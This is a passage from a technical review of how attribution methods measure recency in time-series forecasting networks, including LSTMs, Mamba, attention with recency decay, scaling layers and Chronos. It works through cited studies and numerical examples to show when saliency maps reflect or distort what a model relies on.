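Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019) called the effect on attribution maps vanishing saliency in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, the founding study of the subject. Their derivation makes the decay look steeper than it is. It approximates the factor for each step as $O_\ell(1-\tanh^2 c_\ell)F_\ell$, so the product includes the output gate and the slope of the hyperbolic tangent at every step. In the full LSTM gradient, which Kanuparthi, Arpit and colleagues (2018) had already written out in *h-detach*, the path through the cell state includes those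 two terms only once, at the end. With a forget gate of 0.99, an output gate of 0.5 and a slope of 0.8, the approximation leaves about $10^{-20}$ of the gradient after 50 steps, whereas the cell-state path leaves 0.24. The forget gate controls the decay along that path, as Ismail and colleagues concluded, but a gate close to 1 can preserve the gradient for a long time.

Some of the gradient flows through the hidden states rather than the cell state, because each gate takes the previous $h$ as input. This part is multiplied by a weight matrix at every step. Ismail and colleagues drop these terms on the assumption that they vanish. Kanuparthi and colleagues show that when the weights are large, the terms can instead outgrow the cell-state path, so an LSTM's saliency profile can't be inferred from its forget gates alone. A trained LSTM's attributions also don't have to favour recent inputs.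 LSTMs that predict river flow have attributions reaching back months, and *TempShap* reports no consistent ordering of architectures by recency across its data sets.

### Decay during training leaves real forgetting behind

The same product of derivatives appears in training, because training adjusts the weights using gradients. If the gradient from an old input is tiny, the network receives almost no signal that the input is useful, and may never learn to use it.

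*Gate Initialisation versus Recurrent Dropout and Zoneout in Learning Long Dependencies* (Kholodniak and Prokhorov, 2026) tests how much the starting values of the gates matter. Kholodniak and Prokhorov trained 720 small networks, both LSTMs and a simpler gated design, on two artificial tasks. In one, the network had to add two marked numbers from different halves of a long sequence. In the other, it had to recall at the end which of eight symbols had appeared at the start. Half of the networks started with conventional gate values, and the other half used chrono initialisation, which spreads the starting values so that some units hold their contents for about as long as the whole sequence.

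All 360 networks with chrono initialisation learned their task within 5,000 training updates, but many of the conventional ones did not. On the 200-step version of the addition task, none of the five plain LSTMs with conventional gates had succeeded after 5,000 updates, though all five had by 20,000. A developer who stopped at 5,000 would have had a network that had not learned to use the old values, even though the data required them. The recency in such a network comes from training, and a faithful attribution should show it.

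After 100 updates, Kholodniak and Prokhorov also recorded the gradient at every lag to see whether it predicted success. In pairs of runs with the same settings where only one later learned the task, the successful run had the flatter gradient profile 61% of the time, against 50% by chance, and the result did not hold up when they resampled the random seeds. An early saliency profile therefore poorly predicts what a recurrent network will eventually retain.

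Textbooks tend to merge forgetting with vanishing gradients. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), for example, attributes the fading of a recurrent network's memory to the vanishing gradient problem. Vanishing gradients explain reasonably well why such networks struggle to learn long dependencies, but in a trained network, whether a small gradient means a forgotten input depends on the kind of recurrence.

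### Linear recurrences and state-space models

A linear recurrence has no gates and no hyperbolic tangent. If it starts from a zero state, its forecast is a weighted sum of the inputs:

$$h_\ell = A h_{\ell+1} + B x_\ell, \qquad f(x) = C h_1 = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} C A^{\ell-1} B\, x_\ell$$

The gradient with respect to $x_\ell$ is $CA^{\ell-1}B$, which is the weight the model gives that reading. If $A$ is 0.9 and $B$ and $C$ are 1, the reading at lag 51 has a weight of 0.005, so raising it by 10 megawatts raises the forecast by only 0.05 megawatts. Saliency is tiny there because the forecast barely depends on that reading, and an attribution method that increased the saliency would overstate the dependence.

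State-space models are networks built from layers of such recurrences, usually with nonlinear steps in between. Horbatko (2026) proves in *Sessa* that in any stable linear recurrence with fixed matrices, the weights eventually fall at least exponentially with lag. The proof constrains only the far tail, not the shape of the weights within a finite window. For example, a state of 24 numbers can store the last 24 readings, so a stable linear recurrence can follow the seasonal-naive rule exactly, with all its weight on lag 24.

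In Mamba, a widely used state-space model, the rate of forgetting depends on the input. Each part of the state shrinks at step $r$ by a factor $\exp(-\lambda\Delta_r)$, where $\lambda$ is a trained rate and the network computes the step size $\Delta_r$ from the current input. What survives from an older step is

$$\exp\Big(-\lambda \sum_r \Delta_r\Big)$$

with the sum running over all the steps since. If the network can set $\Delta_r$ close to zero over a long stretch, the state stays frozen and nothing fades. Horbatko shows that forgetting is exponential when the network fails to do this, meaning that the average step size stays above some positive level.

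Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025) prove a stronger-sounding theorem in *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models*. They assume that every retention factor lies strictly between 0 and 1, which holds for Mamba and most related models. The gradient then falls at least exponentially with distance, at a rate set by the largest factor, and they conclude that these models have a recency bias whatever the data. This is consistent with Horbatko's result, because with a largest factor of 0.9999 the bound still allows 98% of a signal to remain after a 168-hour window. The theorem also doesn't require the weights to peak at lag 1. For example, two parts of a state with factors 0.9 and 0.8 and opposite signs give the weights $0.9^{\ell-1} - 0.8^{\ell-1}$, which are zero at lag 1 and largest at lag 7.

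Their measurements are better evidence for the bias than the theorem is. In Mamba language models of several sizes, the logarithm of the gradient fell linearly with distance, both before and throughout training. An untrained network has seen no data, so the decay before training comes from the architecture and its initial parameter values. After training, the text may also contribute, since nearby words help predict the next one.

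Wang and colleagues also tested dependence without using gradients. They trained several networks to classify 32-by-32 images, which the networks read as sequences of 1,024 pixels, and then added noise to the first or last 32 pixels, the top or bottom row of the image.

| Network | Accuracy, clean images | Noise in first 32 pixels | Noise in last 32 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 67.4% | 65.8% | 12.6% |
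| RWKV (related recurrent design) | 47.4% | 46.6% | 15.0% |
| H3 (earlier state-space model) | 65.4% | 65.4% | 56.9% |
| Transformer | 58.0% | 44.7% | 53.5% |

With ten classes, an accuracy of 12.6% is close to chance. The bottom row of a photograph can't contain most of the information about its subject, so the data do not justify this dependence, and the recency lies in the network. It is less clear how Mamba uses the last pixels when they are not replaced by noise. *Block-Biased Mamba for Long-Range Sequence Processing* (2025) points out that some inputs enlarge Mamba's step size, which speeds up forgetting, and that this effect grows steeply with the magnitude of the input. Noise at the end of the sequence may therefore erase what the state held about the rest of the image. In that case, the last pixels control how much of the earlier image Mamba retains, but Mamba does not normally identify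 the subject from them.

Retrieval tests also show recency. Wang and colleagues hid a false statement in a long document, and a Mamba language model with seven billion parameters found it more reliably near the end than near the beginning. A transformer of similar size did about equally well at all positions. *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (2025) likewise reports more accurate recall for items near the end than for those in the middle, which it attributes to newer inputs going through fewer decay steps. When Wang and colleagues fixed one retention factor at 1 and another at 0, recall of distant items improved. This is the most direct evidence that the recurrence itself caused part of the recency.

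These experiments show a case where gradient and memory fade together, but they concern text and images, so they don't establish how much a Mamba load forecaster would rely on recent inputs. *Mamba with Hierarchical Memory* (2026) similarly describes both the gradient and the signal from distant inputs as fading before the model can use them. For such models, a more elaborate attribution method will not reveal a long memory that saliency missed.

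### A small gradient with a large effect

Nonlinear networks can separate the gradient from the memory. Take a state of one number with a recurrent weight of 2, and let the forecast be the final state:

$$h_\ell = \tanh(2h_{\ell+1} + x_\ell), \qquad f(x) = h_1$$

When the readings are 0, a positive state settles at about 0.96 and a negative one at about −0.96. Suppose the state starts at 0, the standardised reading at lag 24 is 2, and all newer readings are 0. The state jumps to about 0.96 and stays there, giving a forecast of 0.96. If the reading at lag 24 were −2 instead, the forecast would be −0.96. The forecast therefore depends entirely on lag 24, but the hyperbolic tangent is so flat near 0.96 that each step-to-step factor is only 0.17, and the saliency at lag 24 is about $10^{-19}$.

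Once the state has settled at 0.96, a later reading has to fall below about −1.9 to flip it, and smaller disturbances die out within a few steps. The network cancels small deviations from its stable state, which both preserves the memory and makes the gradient vanish.

Park, Ságodi and Sokół (2023) describe the general case in *Persistent learning signals and working memory without continuous attractors*, a theoretical study of memory in brains and artificial networks. A system with two stable states can store one bit indefinitely while its sensitivity to the event that set the bit decays to zero. A system with a single resting state, such as a stable linear recurrence, loses both the memory and the sensitivity. Ribeiro, Tiels and colleagues (2019) draw the same distinction in *Beyond exploding and vanishing gradients*. If every update brings any two states closer together, the network forgets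 where it started, but a network with several stable states can store which one it is in. *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (2012) had already linked vanishing gradients to a state that has nearly settled.

In this example, occlusion with a zero baseline changes the forecast from 0.96 to 0, so it attributes the whole change to lag 24. Integrated gradients should do the same, because their attributions must add up to the change in the forecast. But nearly all of the integral comes from the first millionth of the path, where the state is still close to 0 and a tiny input determines which way it moves. A sum of 20 to 300 gradients spread along the path will normally miss that stretch and give an attribution of about 0. The completeness check detects this error because the attributions should add up to 0.96.

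A forecaster could plausibly store coarse facts this way, such as which of the previous section's two kinds of customer it is forecasting, but it is unclear how often trained forecasters do. Ribeiro and colleagues cite earlier work in which forcing recurrent networks to be stable did not hurt performance on the tasks studied, and a network with a single resting state can't store even one bit of information this way. A vanishing gradient in a nonlinear recurrent forecaster is therefore ambiguous until someone changes the old input by a realistic amount and checks whether the forecast changes.

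### The box experiments

Ismail and colleagues studied classification, where the network labels a whole sequence, rather than forecasting. Each of their artificial sequences had 100 features of random noise over 100 time steps. They added 1 to every value inside a rectangular box for one class and subtracted 1 for the other. The box covered the first 30 steps, the middle 40 or the last 30. Only the box distinguished the classes, so an accurate network had to use it, and the network's saliency map should have highlighted the box.

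They scored each map from 0 to 1 by its overlap with the sample. Max pooling, in the second row below, passes on the largest value each part of the state takes at any step. They propose input-cell attention, in the third row, as a remedy.

| Network | Early box: accuracy, overlap | Middle box: accuracy, overlap | Late box: accuracy, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 53.4%, 0.000 | 98.6%, 0.000 | 100.0%, 0.019 |
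| LSTM with max pooling | 99.9%, 0.002 | 100.0%, 0.001 | 100.0%, 0.002 |
| LSTM with input-cell attention | 100.0%, 0.103 | 100.0%, 0.124 | 100.0%, 0.110 |

The LSTM's accuracy on the early box was 53.4%, which is close to guessing with two classes. It had not learned to use the box, so there was no early dependence for its saliency map to show. The early-box result therefore does not support the conclusion Ismail and colleagues drew from the first row, that saliency fails to detect early features. The LSTM had not learned three other data sets either, two with several small boxes and one whose box changed position from sample to sample. Its accuracy on these was between 49% and 52%. It had learned only two of the six data sets in their tables.

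With the middle box, the LSTM classified 98.6% of the sequences correctly, so it must have carried information from the box across at least 30 steps of noise. Yet in the example map that Ismail and colleagues plotted, the saliency lies in the last few steps. The recency here comes from the method, and the saturated network above shows how that can happen.

The overlap scores add little, because a score near zero is not a sign of recency. The measure compares the map with the absolute value of the whole sample, noise included, rather than with the box. If the early box covers half the features, a perfect map, with 1 inside the box and 0 outside, would score only about 0.13. Dividing that map by 100 would lower the score to about 0.002 without moving any of the saliency in time. The LSTM scored only 0.019 even for the late box, where it was fully accurate and its recency should have helped.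 The max-pooled network was almost perfectly accurate but scored close to zero wherever the box was.

Their second measure, a normalised distance between the map and the true box, has a similar weakness. A blank map would score exactly 1, and the plain LSTM scored between 0.985 and 1.006.

They also tested the box at five positions in the sequence. The plain LSTM's map scores rose only when the box was late, while the scores of the network with input-cell attention did not depend on the box's position. The plots show map scores but not accuracies, so we can't tell whether the saliency map failed at the early positions or the model failed to learn.

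### A rest period as a control

Ismail and colleagues ran a better test on brain scans. They trained networks to tell from the activity of 360 brain regions whether a person was gambling or doing a memory task. Each recording had 38 time steps from the task followed by 10 from a rest period. Networks trained on the rest period alone did no better than chance, so those 10 steps held no usable information about the task.

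The rest period at the end of the sequence makes up 21% of its length, but of the 10% of inputs with the highest saliency for the LSTM, more than 70% fell within it. Because this period is known to be uninformative, the data cannot explain why saliency is concentrated there.

They then deleted inputs and measured the loss of accuracy:

| Network tested | Inputs deleted | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
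| LSTM | its own top 10% | 2% |
| LSTM | top 10% of the network with input-cell attention | 6% |
| Network with input-cell attention | its own top 10% | 9.5% |

The first two rows are the important comparison because they use the same network and delete the same number of inputs. The LSTM lost three times as much accuracy when the deleted inputs were chosen using another network's saliency map instead of its own, so it evidently depended on the task period more than its own map indicated. Deleting randomly chosen task-period inputs would have been a useful addition, since removing any 10% from that period might have reduced accuracy by about 6%. That result would weaken the support for the other network's map, but the LSTM's own map would still have understated the importance of the task period.

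The gradient may have been calculated correctly. The LSTM's output may have been most sensitive to small changes in the last few steps, even though those steps did not help it tell the tasks apart. A network that has never learned to ignore its latest inputs will react to noise in them. Saliency measures that reaction, so it is a mistake to read it as a list of what the classification relied on.

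### Changing the network to improve its map

In an ordinary LSTM, each step receives only the current input. Input-cell attention instead gives each step a weighted average of all the inputs so far, using weights that the network learns. This connects the final step directly to the first input, so the gradient no longer has to pass through the whole chain of states. When Ismail and colleagues added the mechanism to only the last ten steps, saliency on the middle box reached further back but still died out.

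The change also raised accuracy on the early box from 53.4% to 100%, so the new network was using information that the old one had never learned to use. Its map is therefore evidence about the new network's computation, not the old one's. Suppose a utility runs an LSTM that does little more than repeat the last load reading, and an analyst trains a version with input-cell attention to explain it. The new version may learn the daily cycle, and its map may show a clear peak at lag 24. An engineer who took that map as an explanation of the deployed forecaster would wrongly conclude that it follows the daily cycle.

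A modified network can still suggest which inputs to test in the original. In the brain-scan test, Ismail and colleagues used the modified network to pick out inputs, then deleted those inputs from the data given to the original network. The deletion links the modified network's map to the original network's behaviour.

### Later tests by overlapping teams

Two follow-up studies share three authors with the original, and both again concern classification. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) reported results only for networks with an accuracy above 95%, so there was probably a real dependence for the methods to find. They generated 70 artificial data sets and replaced masked inputs with new samples from the process that had produced the noise, so the masked sequences still looked normal. For LSTMs, masking the inputs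 that a method ranked highest reduced accuracy about as much as masking random ones. This was true of every method they used, including several that replace inputs instead of computing gradients.

Vanishing gradients therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Across all the architectures they tested, Ismail and colleagues found that the methods usually identified the right time steps but could not tell informative features from uninformative ones within those steps. For a time profile of a single load series, identifying the right time steps is what matters. Maps also became accurate when a convolutional network received the data as a single series. The benchmark is thus strong evidence that maps of LSTMs with many input variables are unreliable, but weaker evidence that they are biased towards the last time steps.

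*Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo, 2021) repeats the box test directly. With ordinary training, the precision and recall of LSTM maps rose as the box moved later. Saliency guided training masks the inputs with the smallest gradients during training and penalises any resulting change in the output. In networks trained this way, the quality of the maps no longer depended on the position of the box.

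Like input-cell attention, this procedure produces a different network. It rewards insensitivity to inputs that already have small gradients, so it can change which inputs the network uses. Removing the time bias also did not make the maps good. Averaged over the ten data sets of the broader benchmark, LSTM maps had lower precision than a random ranking for all six attribution methods, with either kind of training.

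## Attention, scaling layers and patches: recency built into the network

A transformer's attention layers can connect every position in the window directly to every other, so it has no chain of updates like a recurrent network's. In the small transformer that Zhao and colleagues examined, the mean position of the attributions was within 1.5 steps of the middle of a 24-step window on all three data sets. When a transformer does rely more on recent inputs, a component that its designers chose may be the cause, and a faithful attribution map should show the effect.

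### A decay added to the attention scores

An attention layer computes a score for each pair of positions, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and updates each position with a weighted average of what the others hold. Hegazy, Mahoney and Erichson (2026), in *Recency Biased Causal Attention for Time-series Forecasting*, change the scores in two ways. A causal mask sets the score to minus infinity for every position later than the current one, and a recency term $f$ lowers the score as the distance $d$ grows. With $s_{ij}$ for the learned score, the weight that position $i$ gives to an earlier position $j$ is

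$$c_{ij} = \frac{\exp\big(s_{ij} + f(d_{ij})\big)}{\sum_{k \le i} \exp\big(s_{ik} + f(d_{ik})\big)}, \qquad f(d) = -\alpha \log d$$

Because $\exp(-\alpha \log d) = d^{-\alpha}$, the recency term multiplies each weight by a power of the distance. With $\alpha = 1$ and equal scores, a position ten steps back gets a tenth of the weight of a position one step back. ALiBi, a recency term from language models, uses $f(d) = -\alpha d$, which at the same $\alpha$ reduces that fraction to about 1/8,000. A learned score can offset either decay, but the more distant position's score must be higher by 2.3 under the power law and by 9 under ALiBi. The heavy tail of the power law therefore makes distant inputs harder to use, but the model can still use them.

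Hegazy and colleagues put this attention into PatchTST and called the result Powerformer. The table gives the squared error averaged over horizons of 96, 192, 336 and 720 steps. The ETT datasets contain readings from two electricity transformers, taken hourly (h) or every 15 minutes (m).

| Data set | PatchTST | Powerformer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.413 | 0.399 | −3.4% |
| ETTh2 | 0.331 | 0.323 | −2.3% |
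| ETTm1 | 0.352 | 0.345 | −2.0% |
| ETTm2 | 0.258 | 0.253 | −1.7% |
| Weather | 0.226 | 0.223 | −1.2% |
| Electricity | 0.159 | 0.159 | −0.3% |
| Traffic | 0.391 | 0.392 | +0.3% |

Powerformer had the best score in 46 of 56 comparisons among six models and PatchTST in 9, which makes the gain sound larger than it is. Hegazy and colleagues chose the form and rate of the decay separately for each data set and horizon. PatchTST has no such setting, so some of the 1 to 3% gain may come from the extra tuning. In their ablation, the causal mask alone beat ordinary attention, and with the decay added, the model did as well or better in all but one case.

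One result suggests that how much recency is useful depends on the series. With the second power-law form, the best decay per step was faster on the hourly ETT data than on the 15-minute data, so the tuned decay followed elapsed time rather than the number of steps.

The evidence from inside the trained network is harder to interpret. On the weather data, the last layer's attention weights were higher for recent positions even when Hegazy and colleagues computed them without the mask, and they call this strong evidence that the bias is crucial. But the unmasked weights were also close to zero for later positions, and training could not have lowered those directly, because the mask had already set them to zero and cut off their gradient. At least part of the pattern must be a by-product of something else, such as the masked layers below. When they made $\alpha$ trainable, it fell steadily,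 which they attribute to overfitting. To keep it from reaching zero, they had to start from the tuned value and cut the learning rate quickly.

### The same decay with two readouts

A decay in the attention produces a recent peak in the map only if the forecast comes from the end of the window. Suppose a window has four patches with equal scores, $\alpha$ is 1, and a patch's distance to itself counts as 1. The output can come from the last position only or from the average of all four:

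| Readout | Newest patch | Second | Third | Oldest patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last position | 48% | 24% | 16% | 12% |
| Average of all positions | 12% | 20% | 27% | 41% |

Both rows use the same mask. In the second row, the oldest patch contributes to all four positions, while the newest contributes only to its own because a patch cannot affect earlier positions.

PatchTST's output layer is a linear map with separate weights for each position, so training can favour early or late positions. Powerformer's decay makes each patch draw mainly on nearby patches, but this does not tie the forecast to the latest readings. An analyst would have to measure how much the forecast depends on each part of the input, since the decay does not determine this. In a forecaster that reads only the last position, the decay does weight the forecast towards recent readings.

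### Subtracting the last value or the mean

Many forecasters wrap the network in a scaling layer, which lets one network handle series at very different levels. In the general form that *NoRIN* (2026) gives, the layer transforms the window with statistics of that window, the network forecasts, and the layer reverses the transformation with the same statistics. The most common version is reversible instance normalisation. As *Noise or Signal?* (2025) sets out the steps, it computes the window's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, standardises the inputs, runs the network $g$ and restores the scale:

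$$f(x) = \mu + \sigma\, g\!\left(\frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

Other forecasters, such as NLinear, subtract the last value and add it back. The choice can change the map completely. Let $r$ be the value the layer subtracts, and let the network be linear with weights $w_\ell$ that sum to $W$. (Without a constant term, $\sigma$ then cancels.) The gradient is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_\ell} = w_\ell + (1 - W)\,\frac{\partial r}{\partial x_\ell}$$

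With ten inputs and learned weights of 0.05 each, $W$ is 0.5. If the layer subtracts the last value, the second term adds 0.5 only at lag 1, so the gradient is 0.55 there and 0.05 at the other nine lags. If the layer subtracts the window mean, the second term adds 0.05 at every lag, so the gradient is 0.10 throughout. Lag 1 therefore accounts for 55% of the total gradient in the first case and 10% in the second, although the learned weights are the same.

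Both maps are correct, because the two layers turn the same weights into different forecasters. The choice of layer doesn't determine the trained model's profile, though. With either layer, the network can represent any linear forecaster whose weights sum to 1, so in principle training could reach the same function. But the two versions start training as different forecasters. When the weights are close to zero, the last-value version repeats the latest reading and the mean version predicts the window average. Stopping early or penalising large weights keeps the forecaster near that starting point.

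Dividing by $\sigma$ also affects integrated gradients when the baseline is constant, such as the training mean at every lag. All the windows on the straight path from that baseline to the actual input have the same shape at different sizes, so they are identical after standardisation. The gradient is then constant along the path, and integrated gradients reduce to the ordinary gradient times the displacement, however nonlinear the network is. A tiny constant that prevents division by zero makes this slightly inexact. The saturated network in the previous section had an informative stretch near the start of the path. That stretch disappears if the network sits behind this kind of scaling layer, and adding integration steps doesn't recover it.

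The layer is popular, but its exact form is not fully settled. *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization* (Berthelier, Nabil and colleagues, 2026) reports from ablations that several of its components are redundant or even harmful. A developer might therefore change the layer, and so change the attribution map, without losing accuracy.

### Attaching the method before or after the layer

Software can compute attributions for the raw readings or for the scaled values that enter the network. Suppose the last of the ten readings is 60 and the other nine are 50. The last-value forecaster predicts $60 + 9 \times 0.05 \times (-10) = 55.5$.

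| Where the method is attached | Baseline | Lag 1 | Each of lags 2 to 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the layer | 50 at every lag | 5.5 | 0 | 5.5 |
| After the layer | 0 at every lag | 0 | −0.5 | −4.5 |

The map computed before the layer gives all the credit to the latest reading, and the map computed after it gives that reading none. They differ because the attributions before the layer account for how far the forecast is above 50, while those after it account for how far the forecast is below the last reading. The scaled value at lag 1 is zero in every window, so a baseline method attached after the layer with a zero baseline can never give lag 1 any credit, even though that input has the largest effect on the forecast. Saliency after the layer is 0.05 for every lag. A report that such a forecaster shows little recency is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies where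 the method was attached.

### Patches and rollout

Most transformer forecasters split the input window into patches, as PatchTST does. Yehya, Pantea and colleagues (2026) trained the two main designs on the same data in *Investigating the effects of the patch size in Time Series Foundation Models*. Their encoder-only model appends empty patches for the future and fills them all in a single pass, using attention without a causal mask. Their decoder-only model predicts the next patch from the last position. For longer horizons, it repeatedly feeds its forecasts back in as input, which is called rollout.

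In a decoder-only model with patches of 64 hourly readings, the last 64 hours enter the final position directly, while older readings reach it only through attention. The time profile can therefore have a step between lags 64 and 65 that is unrelated to the series. Averaging over windows doesn't remove the step, because the patches line up with the end of each window and the boundary always falls at the same lag. Gradients still give a separate value for each hour within a patch, but attention weights can only locate a dependence to within 64 hours.

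Normalisation can differ between the designs too. The encoder uses one mean and standard deviation for all visible values. The decoder standardises each patch with the values up to the end of that patch, so the oldest readings affect the scaling of every patch, while the newest affect the scaling of only the last patch.

In rollout, the model's own forecasts fill input positions that are read as observations in an attribution map. Suppose a model predicts the next hour as $0.5x_1 + 0.5x_{24}$. To predict the hour after that, it takes half of its first forecast and half of $x_{23}$. If a method explains only this second pass, half of the weight falls on the newest input, which is itself a forecast. Tracing that forecast back to real readings gives weights of 0.25 on lag 1, 0.5 on lag 23 and 0.25 on lag 24, so the recent peak came mostly from stopping the calculation too early.

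Patch size also affects accuracy. On 97 forecasting tasks, Yehya and colleagues' encoder-only models did best with patches of 8, the smallest in the main comparison, which had the lowest error on 57 tasks. The decoder-only models did best overall with patches of 64. On short-horizon tasks, patches of 16 had the most wins on one error measure and patches of 64 on the other, while patches of 128 led on medium and long horizons. Larger patches may do better at longer horizons because they need fewer rounds of rollout, but in these models they also make the input coarser, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

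### What patch size and embedding do in Chronos

In *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models*, a study led from Amazon Web Services, Yu, Maddix and colleagues (2025) mainly compared Amazon's Chronos with its successor Chronos-Bolt, which has the same transformer backbone. They gave two versions of Chronos-Bolt the sum of a slow wave and a fast one, with frequencies of 8 and 117. The version with patches of 1 reading reproduced both waves, but the version with patches of 16 readings largely lost the fast one. Patches dominated by slow movement had much larger attention scores, so the slow wave determined how the network mixed information. Changing the fast frequency to 128, a multiple of 8, greatly improved the forecast. Large patches can therefore weaken a forecasting model's response to rapid movements, including those in the last few readings.

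The models also differ in how they represent a value. Chronos sorts each scaled reading into one of 4,096 bins, each with its own learned vector, while Chronos-Bolt computes the vector with a continuous function. To make the comparison fairer, Yu and colleagues trained a Chronos-Bolt with patches of one reading. In Chronos, positions gave high attention weights to their immediate neighbours and low weights to distant positions. The weights in Chronos-Bolt were more even. Yu and colleagues attribute this difference to the bins, which give similar values more distinct vectors. The two models also have different training losses, which could also explain the difference.

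This locality differs from recency because it is measured from each position in the window rather than from the forecast origin. When the window contained a repeated chaotic pattern, almost all the attention from Chronos's output to its input fell on the most relevant part.

The bins also make saliency maps uninformative. A small change to a reading normally leaves it in the same bin, so the gradient through the bins is zero. Readings can then affect the gradient only through the scaling factor, the window's mean absolute value, which changes equally with every reading's magnitude. A saliency map for a Chronos forecast would therefore be flat, whichever readings the model depends on. Methods that change values by a realistic amount do not have this problem.

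### Copying an earlier stretch

Zhang and Gilpin (2025), in *Context parroting*, describe a strategy that Chronos often follows on chaotic systems. It can be written as a short algorithm that takes the last $D$ values, finds the earlier stretch most similar to them, and copies what came next. They compare this with induction heads, circuits in language models that copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current word. On 135 simulated chaotic systems with 512 values of input, the algorithm was more accurate than the transformer models Chronos, Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM, Time-MoE and Moirai, of which Chronos did best.

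When an algorithm forecasts by copying an earlier reading, the forecast depends on both that reading and the recent ones used to find it. Suppose the last three loads are 40, 50 and 60, and the closest earlier stretch is 41, 50 and 59, followed by 70. The algorithm copies the 70 as its forecast. The forecast's gradient is 1 at the copied reading and zero everywhere else, including at the last three readings, because a small change to them would not alter the match. Saliency therefore assigns the recent readings zero attribution, although the algorithm would have copied from somewhere else if they had been 60, 50 and 40. Replacing all three together would reveal this dependence, but replacing them one at a time might not.

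Recent values can also lead a model to match the wrong earlier part of the series. Yu and colleagues built a wave whose swings grew and then shrank. Chronos matched the shrinking end to the growing part and forecast larger swings, whereas Chronos-Bolt forecast that the swings would keep shrinking.

### What the internal states contain and what the forecast uses

Other studies examine pretrained forecasters with probes, simple models trained to predict a property of the time series from the network's internal states. *On the Internal Semantics of Time-Series Foundation Models* (2025) reports that probes can easily recover local structure, such as first-order autoregression, level shifts and trend, from early layers, while deeper layers specialise in dispersion and change points.

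A probe may recover a property from a model's internal states even if that property does not affect the forecast. Mavani, Atri and Ji (2026), in *What Does an Observability Foundation Model Know?*, tested this on Toto, a decoder-only forecaster of computer-system metrics that reads patches of 64 values. They blended internal states from series that were about to become bursty into those from series that would stay calm. The probe's reading of future burstiness rose as intended in all five splits of the data, but the forecasts were burstier than those made with a randomly chosen donor series in fewer than half of the cases on average. The random donors were not matched on other properties, which may have blurred the comparison. Even so, recovering the latest value from a deep layer with a probe would not show that the forecast depends on it.

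Mishra (2026), in *Dissecting Chronos*, instead trained sparse autoencoders to break a layer's activity into many separate features, then deleted features one at a time or in groups. In the middle of the encoder, 1,024 features tracked upward level shifts and only 45 tracked seasonality. Deleting 64 features there raised the forecast error from 2.61 to 25.32. In the last encoder layer, 1,439 features tracked seasonality, but deleting 64 lowered the error from 3.62 to 2.73. Mishra concludes that Chronos relies on detecting abrupt changes more than on recognising periodic patterns.

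That would matter for recency, because readings from before a level shift are a poor guide to the new level, but Mishra did not trace the features back to particular lags. His finding that all 392 single deletions increased the error is also weaker than it looks. Each deletion replaced the layer's activity with the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction, and he compared the result with the original network. In the largest run, deleting any one of 200 different features raised the error by almost the same amount (mean 2.37, standard deviation 0.03), a pattern that reconstruction error alone would produce.

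In *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) measured positional bias more directly by calculating how much each input position contributed to language models' next-word predictions, layer by layer. Recency increased with depth, and the profiles stayed stable when they scrambled the words. Scrambling removes most of the reason to prefer the latest words, so the remaining recency has to come from the model.

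### Recency when the informative value is old

A decay that lowers the average error on benchmarks may still hurt when the forecast depends on something far back. Hegazy and colleagues tested this with the flip-flop task, in which a network reads a string of instructions to write a digit to memory, ignore a digit or recall the last one written. The hard test strings contain many ignored digits after the last write, so the digit to recall is far back. An ordinary two-layer transformer was right about 85% of the time. With ALiBi's exponential decay, accuracy fell to about 75%, and a smoothed sliding window did very poorly. With the power-law decay, accuracy was close to 100%.

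All three additions favour recent positions, but only the power law left the old digit easy enough to reach. The power law also did better than no decay, so suppressing the distractions helped too. On forecasting data, Powerformer's gain shrinks to almost nothing or becomes a small loss in the last two rows of its table, which cover electricity use and road traffic. Both are highly periodic, and Hegazy and colleagues explain that long, even attention suits such series better.

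Foundation models may have a similar weakness, though the evidence is mixed. In *Causal Analysis for Time Series Foundation Models*, Jander, van Heeswijk and Mes (2026) gave Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 200 steps of artificial series and had them forecast the next 200. They report that both models overestimate persistence, because forecasts of first-order autoregressions had a higher step-to-step correlation than the inputs. But the best forecast of such a series soon settles at the mean, and even a tiny drift can give a nearly flat line a high step-to-step correlation. For every autoregressive coefficient except 0.98, both models' forecasts were close to zero, the true mean. A model that relied too much on the last reading would have stayed near that reading.

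Their series with a trend that reverses at fixed intervals is a better test, because the time of the next reversal depends on when the earlier ones happened. Chronos-2 failed to continue the pattern once the interval reached 50 steps, and TimesFM-2.5 once it reached 25. Jander and colleagues note that longer intervals also leave fewer reversals in the window, so the models could be failing because they have too few examples, not because they ignore old inputs. At 25 steps, however, the window still contains seven reversals. Separating the two explanations would require lengthening the window along with the interval, to move the reversals further back without changing their number.

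## How baselines, weighting and pruning in the method tilt the map

The last two sections traced attribution peaks at recent time steps mainly to the network. An attribution method can also create or remove such a peak, even when the network and the input window stay the same.

### The baseline

Suppose a forecaster predicts the next value as the average of the last ten, and the series has risen steadily from 1 at lag 10 to 10 at lag 1. Every lag has a weight of 0.1, and the forecast is 5.5. Because this forecaster is linear, integrated gradients, occlusion and Shapley values all give each lag 0.1 times the difference between its value and the baseline. The shares below use the absolute values of these attributions.

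| Method | Lag 10 | Lag 1 | Share on last three lags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency (no baseline) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 30% |
| Baseline 0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 49% |
| Baseline 1 (oldest value) | 0 | 0.9 | 53% |
| Baseline 5.5 (window mean) | −0.45 | 0.45 | 42% |
| Baseline 10 (latest value) | −0.9 | 0 | 7% |

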